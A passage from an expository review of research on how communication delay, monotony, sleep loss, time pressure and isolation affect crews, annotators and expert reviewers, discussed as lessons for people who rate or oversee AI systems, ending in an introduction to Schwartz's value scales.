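
In *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams*, Carter, Lungeanu and colleagues (2026) studied how delay affects teams that still have to work together. According to *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure* (Tekip, 2026), volunteers at Michigan State University played mission control for HERA crews, and the researchers then used a computer model to simulate a larger sample. They concluded that delay harms teams mainly by making it hard for people with different expertise to concentrate on the same problem at the same time.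 They recommend simple messages, experience with the task and shared leadership. Delay may have the opposite effect within the crew. In Plummer's study, crew members' goals for the day became more alike when the delay began.

Autonomy also makes a crew more dependent on its own leaders. *Leading the Crew to Mars*, by the research group SONIC, reports that leadership in HERA was often shared, sometimes hierarchical and occasionally fragmented. On an eight-month mission in Moscow, one member had to leave after an accident. The others disagreed about what had happened and split into factions with rival leaders. DeChurch considers this kind of split worse than having a single leader.

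The best figures on how much crews tell mission control come from SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated Moon mission in the chambers used for Mars-500. In *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) analysed the messages of the crew's three women and three men. In the first ten days, when the crew could phone without delay, they made or received 320 calls lasting eleven hours in total. Communication was then delayed by five minutes each way until the last ten days, when they could again phone without delay. In those last ten days there were 34 calls, lasting an hour and seventeen minutes in total.

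Neither period had any delay, so the delay cannot have directly caused the difference. A new crew has many questions, and by the later period this one had learned to manage. The crew's video messages also fell from 200 in the first week to fewer than 120 a week at the end, and the crew mentioned problems and made requests less often in them. But contact rose again around the simulated landing, when there was more to discuss, so the crew had probably not turned away from mission control.

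The Mars-500 crew's relations with mission control seem to have been worse. According to Supolkina and colleagues, the men found they could solve problems themselves without harming the mission. They reported fewer of their needs and made more decisions alone, which sometimes left mission control without the information it needed to help. When it took too long to confirm something by message, each side began to act on assumptions about the other, and both became dissatisfied. Contact increased around the landing here too, but so did critical remarks. Basner and colleagues recorded 23 conflicts with mission control in the first half of the mission and 12 in the second, apparently leaving out the month of the landing. Relations may have improved, or there may have been fewer conflicts only because the crew and mission control talked less.

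Researchers call this pattern "detachment", but they use the word differently. Supolkina and colleagues apply it mainly to crews that communicate less and rely more on their own judgment. *Living on the edge* describes it as directing built-up negative feelings at mission control, which can grow into a shared refusal to take advice. It also cites the SIRIUS work as reporting a decline in both positive and negative emotion. But in the crew's videos, only three of the six members became less expressive overall. Two became more expressive, one showing more signs of fear and sadness and the other more signs of joy.

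The SIRIUS crew mostly coped, while the Mars-500 crew also drifted away from the people who were supposed to help them. It is harder to tell whether either crew deliberately withheld problems, because an unreported problem and one that never occurred look the same in a count of messages. Supolkina and colleagues also left out private conversations for ethical reasons, and a crew member might well tell a psychologist what she would not tell mission control.

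The SIRIUS members with low anxiety made requests and criticisms, while those with moderate anxiety made neither. The more anxious members shared plenty of other information and talked more about keeping themselves under control. With only six people, this difference could easily be due to personality, but it would be unwise to assume that crew members who make no requests have no needs. A better test would compare a crew's reports with an independent record of problems on board, such as a log of equipment faults.

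## Monotony, fatigue and attention

By the fifth hidden-profile puzzle, the crews in Houston may have been bored, mentally tired or short of sleep, and each problem would need a different remedy. Monotony is a lack of variation in a person's circumstances. Boredom is roughly the feeling of wanting something to engage one's mind and not finding it. Mental fatigue builds up with mental work. *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* describes it as a loss of vigilance that worsens with time spent on a tedious but demanding task, though demanding work can also tire people without being tedious. Sleep loss is sleeping less than one needs.

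Monotony, boredom, mental fatigue and sleep loss can each occur without the other three. A woman who knits plain squares all evening has a monotonous task, but she may be wide awake and content. A teenager can be bored at a wedding with a band and fireworks. A court interpreter who slept for nine hours may be mentally exhausted by noon after a gripping trial with very different witnesses. A man who was up all night with his newborn is short of sleep when his parents arrive to meet the baby, but he is not bored and has not yet had to concentrate on anything.

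The same differences appear in crews' own ratings. Nasrini, Hermosillo and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Performance During Confinement and Sleep Restriction*, surveyed crews every day during two-week missions in HERA. The crews rated their mental fatigue as medium to high but reported little boredom or monotony. After a night without sleep, their ratings of mental fatigue rose, while those of boredom and monotony did not change significantly.

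### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. They had to report the double jumps. These were easy enough to see, but people missed more of them after the first half hour of a two-hour session.

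Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* reports that they usually study it in tasks lasting from 40 minutes to several hours, and attributes the strain to keeping one's attention on something monotonous rather than to the difficulty of the task. Similar declines occur in air traffic control and airport baggage screening, even when people can correct their answers.

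Another common test reverses the task. People press a key for every digit that appears on a screen except 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit, and the test measures how often they fail to stop themselves when a 3 appears. Researchers also occasionally ask people what they were thinking about. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* describes how errors and reports of unrelated thoughts typically increase together.

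One explanation is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, which people cannot replenish while the task continues. This would explain why accuracy falls more in tasks that also require people to keep locations in mind, a finding that *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites. The main alternative is that the task demands too little to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. On this view, a night guard who misses an intruder on his screens still has plenty of attention but is using it to plan his new kitchen.

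The two explanations predict different results if someone offers the guard a large reward for spotting the next intruder. The offer should help if his mind is wandering, but not much if he has run out of attention. Rewards do help, according to *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe newer experiments in which greater motivation or interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. These results count against the simplest version of the exhaustion theory. However, the decline shrank but did not disappear, and people may have a reserve of effort that they use only when it is worthwhile.

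Some newer theories combine the two ideas. According to one, people gradually lose the control that keeps their attention on the task, rather than running out of attention. According to another, the decline is a choice people make as they keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory explains all the findings.

Researchers also disagree about what gets worse. A baggage screener who misses a knife may have become less able to tell knives from combs, or may want more certainty before stopping a bag. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart sensitivity, and the level of certainty required the criterion. *Deconstructing the vigilance decrement* (2026), a paper cited by Lupiáñez and colleagues, reports changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. If that is right, a tired screener can still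 recognise a knife when she is paying attention, so helping her pay attention may be more useful than training her to recognise knives.

A rater who compares two answers must respond to every pair, so the task differs somewhat from that of Mackworth's volunteers. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one by one, nearly all of them harmless, has a task much closer to theirs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they are permitting.

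### Test scores in isolated crews

Nasrini and colleagues gave ten short computer tests to 32 people in eight HERA missions, four lasting one week and four lasting two. The tests covered memory, reasoning, reaction speed, recognising emotions in faces, and willingness to take risks, among other things. Crews took them every day, usually just before bed. Over the missions, they became faster on nine of the ten without becoming less accurate. Their accuracy improved slightly on two tests, by about 0.02 standard deviations per session.

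The crews also took more risks in a game where players earn more the further they inflate a balloon but lose their earnings if it bursts. The increase was 0.04 standard deviations per session, or about half a standard deviation over two weeks of daily testing. Confinement may have made the crews bolder, but they may also have learned how far they could safely inflate the balloons.

Practice may also have hidden a decline in the HERA crews' other results. Astronauts and mission controllers who took the same tests outside a mission became more accurate on several tests where the crews did not. But the crews used tablets and the comparison group used laptops, so Nasrini and colleagues could not tell whether the mission or the device caused the difference.

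Sleep loss had clearer effects. In the one-week missions, the crews stayed up until about three in the morning one night and recognised fewer emotions in faces that night, but their other scores did not change significantly. In the two-week missions, they stayed awake for about 40 hours. They became slower and less accurate on the reaction test and slower on two others, but their recognition of emotions did not clearly decline. If sleep loss reliably made people worse at reading faces, the effect should have been clearer after the longer deprivation, so the first result needs to be replicated.

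Flynn-Evans, Kirkley and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions*, studied a milder but much longer sleep shortage. Twenty people in five HERA missions had five hours in bed on weeknights and eight at weekends. Four of the missions lasted 45 days, and the crews took a five-minute reaction test five times a day on 15 of those days.

| Measure | Trend over the mission |
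|---|---|
| Average reaction time | worsened, p < 0.01 |
| Fastest tenth of reactions | worsened, p < 0.01 |
| Lapses (over half a second) | no significant trend, p = 0.14 |
| Slowest tenth of reactions | no significant trend, p = 0.91 |
| Self-rated fatigue | no significant trend, p = 0.57 |

The slowest reactions already averaged more than half a second at the start, which suggests that the crews were short of sleep from early on. They felt more tired after five hours in bed than after eight, but they did not report growing fatigue over the weeks in which their reactions slowed. A person on this schedule may notice the effect of a short night but miss a gradual decline. But the crews rated their fatigue only once a day, with the first test of the morning, so the ratings could have missed tiredness that developed later in the day.

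Flynn-Evans and colleagues had no comparison crew that slept full nights on the same mission, so they could not separate the effect of short nights from that of 45 days in a habitat. The better scores after longer nights suggest that sleep played a part. Fifteen people who lived in groups of four on a similar schedule for six weeks also took the ten-test battery. Their sustained attention declined most (standardised effect −0.69), followed by spatial orientation (−0.29). The other eight abilities, including abstract reasoning and decisions about risk, did not change significantly.

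Longer stays with more sleep have produced surprisingly little decline in average scores. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* reports no group-level change in several long European, Russian and Antarctic missions, but adds that people with depressive symptoms, or with high stress and poor sleep, seem more vulnerable. In the polar study *Exercise in Isolation*, the scores of both active and inactive people improved by about a third, probably through practice, though the trend was not statistically significant. *Extreme Environment Effects on Cognitive Functions* detected no decline at Concordia either, but that study had no control group and no tests from before the expedition, so it would have missed any decline that began on arrival.

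Test scores therefore do not simply follow mood. At Concordia, one crew became lonelier, but the tests there have not shown a matching loss of ability. In HERA, a sleepless night impaired attention without making people significantly unhappier or more stressed. Mood and attention are not measured on a common scale, so the sizes of their declines can't be compared, and much of the evidence comes from different crews. Still, a cheerful rater may be inattentive, and asking how she feels would not be enough to check her attention.

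### The brain study at Neumayer III

The best-known evidence that a polar winter affects thinking comes from Alexander Stahn and colleagues, who followed five men and four women through fourteen months at Neumayer III in Antarctica. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain* (2019) reports that the team gave them cognitive tests before, during and after the expedition, took regular blood samples, and compared brain scans from before and after. Nine people who did not go took the same tests. Only eight of the expedition members had scans, according to the medical news site the limbic.

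The scans showed shrinkage in the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain involved in memory and spatial thinking. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a review, puts the loss at 7.2 per cent, plus or minus 3. Blood levels of a protein that helps nerve cells grow had fallen within three months and were still low six weeks after the expedition. *COVID-19—The largest isolation study in history* (Choukér and Stahn, 2020) reports that two areas at the front of the brain also lost volume.

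Choukér and Stahn describe "lower cognitive performance" in spatial processing and in resolving conflicts between responses. The institute reports more specifically that people normally improve when they repeat such tests, and that those whose dentate gyrus had shrunk more improved less. A smaller improvement is still a disadvantage, but it does not mean that people came home unable to do what they could do before. Tests of manual dexterity, and those that relied mainly on motor speed and attention, showed no reduction.

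With eight scans, one or two unusual people could account for much of the link between brain volume and learning. The comparison group makes it more likely that something about the expedition caused the changes, but it cannot show whether the cause was isolation, monotony, darkness or something else. The test of selective attention, the ability to ignore irrelevant information, probably matters more for AI oversight than the scans do, because a rater needs that ability to find one serious mistake in a long, fluent answer.

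Choukér and Stahn did not know whether the brain changes would reverse. Horvath (2025), in *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*, reports on later work at Concordia with 25 people from two crews, who stayed for an average of 12.7 months. Some areas of their brains were smaller immediately after the winter, but most of these changes had disappeared six months after their return. People who slept better lost less brain volume. Good sleep may have protected them, or lower stress may have both improved their sleep and limited the loss.

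### Annotators whose labels drift

Unlike a polar crew, people who label data can go home in the evening, but they may make the same kind of decision thousands of times. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets between March and May.

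The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree as often as they would by labelling at random. With five labels, two people choosing at random would agree a fifth of the time, so kappa is the observed rate of agreement minus 0.2, divided by 0.8. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means the share of tweets on which pairs of annotators agreed fell from about 94 per cent to about 68 per cent.

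Over the same period, the students gave the same label to more tweets in a row. Their average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "autopilot", which may be right, but run length also depends on what the tweets contain. In the finished dataset, about 43 per cent of the labels are neutral, 42 per cent negative and 15 per cent positive. A perfectly attentive person labelling that mixture in random order would average about 1.6 tweets per run. A somewhat larger share of neutral tweets in the later batches could therefore lengthen the runs without anyone paying less attention.

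Labeling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, when the students were no longer getting much faster. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

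The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share a similar state of mind, and that university deadlines later spread the work out. The students could not see one another's labels, but three people who label hundreds of tweets almost simultaneously may well be sitting together and talking. The long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, so the lower agreement may partly reflect other changes by then. There was no answer key, so accuracy may not have fallen as much as agreement.

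Image labels can be checked against known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) used records from 2,571 online workers who each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories, such as cats and ships. On average, the workers were right 94.9 per cent of the time, but the accuracy of 18 of them fell by more than ten percentage points between the first hundred pictures and the second. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder pictures do not explain the falls.

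If every worker had a constant 95 per cent chance of being right, only one or two of them would show a fall that large by luck. The accuracy of most of the 18 therefore probably did change, though half had failed the dataset's attention checks and some were answering almost at random throughout. Mou and colleagues selected three of the 18 because their accuracy changed in different ways. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another dropped to about 15 per cent and recovered. The third improved, declined and partly recovered.

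These three people show that accuracy can change a great deal within one session, but the researchers chose them for their drift, so their results don't show how often this happens. The full 18 are only 0.7 per cent of the workers. That figure counts only large falls in a short, easy task, so it would be a poor estimate for someone who spends a whole day comparing long answers to medical questions.

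### Breaks, sleep and varied work

Mou and colleagues describe an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists that provides some evidence about breaks during a longer working day. It measured how similar each draft was to the final version after a senior colleague's review. Similarity generally fell over the day but rose temporarily around midday, and this rise was weaker towards the end of the week. A lunch break may have helped, but the trainees may also have had easier cases at midday. Also, a tired reviewer who corrects less would make a poor draft look better.

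Mou and colleagues wanted to use this pattern to test a system that decides whether a person or an AI model should handle each case. When they converted the pattern to a realistic range of accuracy for radiologists, the changes were too small to alter the system's decisions over the week, so they exaggerated the changes for the test.

Recovery from lost sleep depends on how the loss built up. The HERA crews' reaction scores improved again when they had ten hours in bed after the sleepless night. After repeated five-hour nights, two longer nights each weekend did not restore the fifteen people's accuracy. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* cites an earlier laboratory experiment in which deficits from a week of five-hour nights remained after one night of recovery sleep. Naps may help. *Regular napping mitigates the onset of cognitive fatigue* reports that result from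 a test of habitual afternoon naps in 32 volunteers with a growing sleep debt. A coffee break is unlikely to help much when a rater has slept badly for a month.

The case for varied work is mostly theoretical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, but did not test this. A new task should help if attention declines because the mind wanders, since the new task would be more interesting. But if attention declines because people run out of some mental resource, a new task should help only if it uses a different resource. In that case, switching from one set of chatbot answers to another might achieve very little.

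Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest having annotators relabel a few items from their training at the start of each batch. Repeating this check before and after a break or a change of task would show whether performance had recovered, provided that the annotators did not simply remember their earlier answers.

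## Time pressure

A rested, attentive person can still judge badly if she has too little time. Time pressure means having less time than a task needs, or feeling as if one has less. People use the term for a short time limit, the feeling of being up against a deadline, and having too many tasks at once. These often occur together, but they don't have to.

A short time limit need not create pressure if the task takes little time. A waiter has about three seconds to tell a customer whether the soup contains meat, but he is under no pressure if he knows the answer. Some oversight schemes rely on this by dividing a hard question into short tasks. People can also feel pressure because they are wrong about a deadline. A man who thinks his train leaves at 6.10 rather than 7.10 because he misread his ticket will run through the station with an hour to spare. Pressure can also arise when several tasks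 need attention at once, even if there is enough time for them in total. A mother cooking Sunday lunch has enough time for the gravy, the beans and a call from her sister, but not if all three need her at half past twelve.

Having too little time can also affect people who do not feel rushed. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments on defaults, the options that take effect unless a person chooses something else. Defaults influenced people more when they decided quickly, and little or not at all when they took longer. This held even for participants who did not know their time was limited, so asking people whether they felt rushed would not reveal every effect of having too little time.

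### Speed and accuracy

Psychologists often explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a birdwatcher is deciding whether a distant bird is a crow or a rook. Each glance gives her a little evidence, some of it misleading. In the model, her thinking is a running total that starts at zero, rises with evidence for the right answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one. She gives the right answer if the total reaches the threshold *a* first, and the wrong one if it reaches −*a* first.

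The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the right answer. If the random noise has a size of one unit, the chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−2*va*)). In other words, the odds of being right are exp(2*va*) to one. The average time to reach a threshold is (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*va*), in arbitrary units. With a drift of 1, the model gives these results:

| Threshold *a* | Correct answers | Average time |
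|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

A birdwatcher who lowers her threshold from 1 to 0.5 answers in less than a third of the time, but her accuracy falls from 88 to 73 per cent. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 improves her accuracy by only ten points and takes two and a half times as long. How much accuracy she loses by hurrying also depends on how clear the evidence is. If the bird is close and the drift is 3, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduces her accuracy only from 99.8 to 95 per cent.

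Besides lowering the threshold, people can save time by reading less. Someone who skips half of a long answer is working from worse evidence, which means a lower drift in the model, and tiredness may have a similar effect. The basic model also assumes that the evidence favours the right answer from the start, but some questions have a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people first think the ball costs 10p, when it actually costs 5p. *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin, 2024) used a test built from questions of this kind and found that a forced delay encouraged deliberation while time pressure hindered it.

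Questions of value fit the model less well because neither threshold is the correct one. Researchers can instead let the thresholds stand for two options and the drift for how strongly a person prefers one of them. People with strong preferences, whether generous or selfish, should then decide faster than people with weak ones. Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues examine this pattern in decisions about sharing money in *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*. On this reading, time pressure makes choices more random. If 88 out of 100 people would choose honesty over kindness with plenty of time, but only 73 would when rushed, their values may seem to have shifted when their choices have only become less consistent.

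Even this version leaves out much of what people do when they think about values. For example, a woman wonders whether to report a colleague who has padded his expenses. On the first evening she weighs loyalty against honesty. Two days later she realises that someone else may get the blame, and then that she could talk to him first. She has changed what she thinks the question is about and found a new option, rather than just collecting more of the same evidence. A model with two fixed thresholds and a steady drift cannot represent either change.

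### Cooperation against the clock

In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people cooperate more when they have to decide quickly. They theorized that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, and that people act selfishly in a one-off game only once they have had time to see that selfishness benefits them there.

They tested this with a game for four strangers. Each player gets $4 and decides how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others contribute all of theirs, she ends up with $10 and the others get $6 each. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among students who kept to these limits, those in a hurry contributed 15.3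 percentage points more of their money.

The original analysis excluded about half of the participants under time pressure because they had missed the deadline. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Of those with a deadline, 65.9 per cent missed it, while only 7.5 per cent of those told to wait answered too soon. When the researchers excluded both groups, hurried people again seemed more generous, by 10.4 points. With everyone included, the difference was −0.4 points (95 per cent interval −2.6 to 1.9).

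The results from Copenhagen show how excluding people who broke the time limits can create an effect. The 107 people given a deadline gave 53.5 per cent of their money on average, and the 109 told to wait gave 61 per cent, so hurried people were, if anything, less generous. But the 42 people who met the deadline gave 73.3 per cent, while the 65 who missed it gave about 41 per cent. If one counts only people who kept to the limits, the hurried group gave 73.3 per cent and the waiting group gave 60 per cent, and hurrying appears to make people more generous. More likely, people who decide quickly tend to give more anyway, and the deadline separated them from the rest.

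Including everyone, even people who missed the deadline, tests the effect of being told to hurry rather than of hurrying itself. In Allahabad, people with a ten-second deadline took 41 seconds on average, and only eight of 88 met it. In the other twenty laboratories, people with a deadline averaged between 11 and 16 seconds, compared with 22 to 34 seconds for those told to wait. The instruction roughly halved the time people took but made no measurable difference to how much they gave. Bouwmeester and colleagues add that this result could hide a real effect only if people who missed the deadline had reacted in the opposite way to those who met it.

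Rand disagrees. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, he pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and found that intuition favours cooperation in games where selfishness pays. Evans and Rand (2018) cite two experiments in which people practised beforehand, so fewer missed the deadline. Deliberation still reduced cooperation in both.

In a larger set of 82 experiments, including the replication, time limits and other ways of encouraging intuition had a smaller average effect, raising contributions by 2.2 points. But six of the experiments had told participants to trust emotion over reason, which may have hinted at the result the experimenter wanted. Without those six, the effect was about one point and could be due to chance. The estimate for time limits alone was 0.6 points. Studies with fewer missed deadlines did not find larger effects, which counts against Rand's explanation for the failed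 replications. Time pressure probably has little effect on the average person's generosity in these games.

A small average effect could still hide larger effects in particular situations. According to *The Games We Play*, which reports two studies with 304 adults, people short of time look first at whichever information seems most important and may have to decide before they reach the rest, rather than falling back on automatic kindness or selfishness. If so, the effect of a time limit depends on the game and how the experimenter presents it, which could explain why the results conflict.

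### Moral dilemmas

In a sacrificial dilemma, a person can save several people only by killing one, for example by pushing him in front of a runaway tram. Greene, one of Rand's co-authors, argues that a quick emotional reaction makes people reject the killing, while slower reasoning favours saving the larger number. If he is right, a time limit should make people less willing to approve of the killing.

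Published experiments give this prediction little support. Studies have restricted people's time, given them a second task, tired them out or told them how to think. Their combined results lean in the predicted direction, but the effect is not statistically significant, even for dilemmas like the tram, which theorists consider the best test. A small effect is still possible, and the results concern what people say is right, not what they would do.

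Some time limits in this research include reading time. Someone with eight seconds to read a dilemma and answer it may miss that the man on the bridge is a stranger, or that there are five people on the track rather than two. Her answer could change because she read poorly rather than because her moral reasoning changed. Other kinds of moral choice may be more sensitive to time. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports effects on people's willingness to punish others for behaving badly.

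### Busy periods on analog missions

Analog missions include busy periods and staged emergencies, but a crew's workload rarely changes without other conditions changing too. The mock landing in Mars-500 brought extra work, but it was also the most novel and eagerly awaited part of the seventeen months. Conflicts with mission control peaked around then, and the SIRIUS-19 crew had more contact with the ground around its landing. Both changes may have come from having more to discuss rather than from hurrying, and neither shows whether the crew's judgment got better or worse.

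Pressure might help a bored crew. One theory of vigilance is that attention fails because a task demands too little. If so, an alarm should restore it. Plummer's crews in HERA improved at the asteroid task, which left little time to think, but practice is a better explanation than pressure. To find out whether pressure helps, researchers would have to give a crew equally difficult versions of a task at a slow and a fast pace, in random order, on both quiet and busy days. Even then, a staged emergency in Houston, where help is close by, may not feel like a real one.

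### Hurried experts with AI advice

An experiment with pathologists comes closer to overseeing AI. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged twenty images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others.

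For half of the images in each round, the experts saw a ten-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. The researchers based the limit on the fastest pilot participant's average time, so it was probably too short for most people. Experts could still answer late, which avoided the exclusions that spoiled the cooperation studies.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed other aspects of the same data.

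| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Weight on the expert's own earlier estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Right judgments overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

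The countdown made unaided experts slightly less accurate. The reported P of 0.045 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The countdown made even less difference when experts had the AI's help, and hurried experts with AI did better than unhurried experts without it. But the round with AI always came second, so practice or having already seen the images may explain some of the improvement.

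The weights measure how much each estimate influenced the final answer. An expert who first said 40 per cent, saw the AI's 60 and settled on 50 would have given the two estimates equal weight. Under the countdown, experts relied somewhat more on the AI, which is sensible if the AI is better than the expert but harmful if it is worse. Some of the shift may be an artefact. The experts had apparently also made their earlier estimates for these images under time pressure, and a hurried estimate is a less exact record of what someone thinks. The analysis would then understate the weight experts gave their own estimates and could overstate the weight they gave the AI's.

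Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years in the job relied less on the AI. People under time pressure relied more on automated advice in some other experiments and less in others.

The researchers counted a judgment as overturned if the expert's estimate crossed 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert moved from the correct side of this cut-off to the wrong side after wrong advice from the AI. In another 29, an expert corrected a wrong judgment after correct advice. The 7 per cent is a share of all judgments, including those where the AI was right, so wrong advice misled experts in more than 7 per cent of the cases where it was given. However, a few experts may have crossed the cut-off by chance, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give exactly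 the same answer.

The countdown did not change how often this happened. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made the resulting errors more severe. But the averages, 19.4 without the countdown and 27.8 with it, come from only 19 cases each, and the errors varied so widely that chance could easily explain the difference.

### Did hurrying reduce confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to increase this bias, but concluded that it reduced it. They looked at cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer were all too high or all too low. In these cases, the closer the AI's estimate was to the expert's first estimate, the closer the final answer was to the AI's estimate. This relationship was weaker with the countdown, with a slope of 0.56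 compared with 0.65 without it.

A slope like this can appear without any confirmation bias. Suppose an expert always gives the AI's figure a weight of 0.4. If her first estimate is 40 and the AI's figure is 60, she ends up at 48, 12 points from the AI. If the AI's figure is 45, she ends up at 42, 3 points away. She treats the advice the same way in both cases, but her final answer is closer to the AI's when they agreed more at the start, and the slope is 0.6. A fall in the slope from 0.65 to 0.56 may therefore mean only that the weight on the AI rose from 0.35 to 0.44, much like the rise in the table.

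The researchers recognised that fixed weights could produce the pattern, so they also compared AI estimates by their distance from the expert's own wrong estimate. Experts gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of their own and 0.43 when it was further away. They were also more confident when it was close. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, although the researchers selected the close cases by stricter rules than the distant ones. But they did not make this comparison separately for hurried and unhurried judgments. The experiment therefore suggests that hurried experts rely more on AI advice, but does not show whether they become more or less inclined to accept advice that agrees with them.

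Extra time does not always protect people from wrong advice, and how they use it may matter as much as how much they have. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), people could research an AI's answers online before judging them. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. In another experiment by the same researchers, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better on questions that the AI had got wrong.

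Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the pathologists' countdown also differs from the pressure they face at work. A pathologist normally has a pile of samples to finish rather than ten seconds for each. She can spend four minutes on a difficult one and make up the time on the easy ones, if she can tell which are which. A rater with a daily quota has the same freedom, but a fluent answer with one serious mistake may look like an easy one.

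## Values: what changes, and what counts as a change

A deadline or a bad night's sleep can change what people choose without changing what they care about. To find out whether months of isolation also change people's values, researchers need a measure that people can answer repeatedly. Most of the crews described below filled in a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz.

Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, treats values as goals that help people meet their bodily needs, get along with others and keep their group alive. His original theory has ten values.

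| Value | What matters to someone who ranks it high |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules |
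| Tradition | The customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is often with |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Adjacent values are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. A man who drives his elderly neighbour to the shops every Saturday acts on benevolence and, if his church encourages this kind of help, on tradition as well. But he can't use the same time to pursue achievement by working to get ahead of his colleagues.

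The version these crews used has 21 short portraits. One describes a man who wants to make his own decisions and likes to plan freely without depending on others. Respondents rate how much this man is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much), and a high rating counts towards self-direction. Most people finish in two to five minutes.

The scores are rough because most values have only two portraits. Schwartz gives their average reliability as 0.57, where 1 would mean that answers to the portraits for each value were perfectly consistent. A change in one man's score from one month to the next may therefore be noise.

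Some people agree with almost every portrait, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores. A score of 0 then means that a value is about as important to the person as their values are on average. If the person later rates one value lower and the others exactly as before, the scores for the others still rise slightly.

### Four ways an answer can change

A man reads a portrait of someone devoted to his family and friends. In March he says the person is very much like him, and in June only a little like him. A toothache may have put him in a bad mood in June, in which case he should give his earlier answer again once his mood improves.

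Or he may have had something else on his mind. Psychologists call a value salient when it comes readily to mind. If he had spent the afternoon by the pool at his brother's new house, wealth might have been salient. He might have rated it higher and kindness lower, and still have driven across town that evening to fix his mother's boiler. Salience matters in its own right, because a value that does not come to mind is unlikely to influence a decision (*Values psychological perspectives*, 2015).

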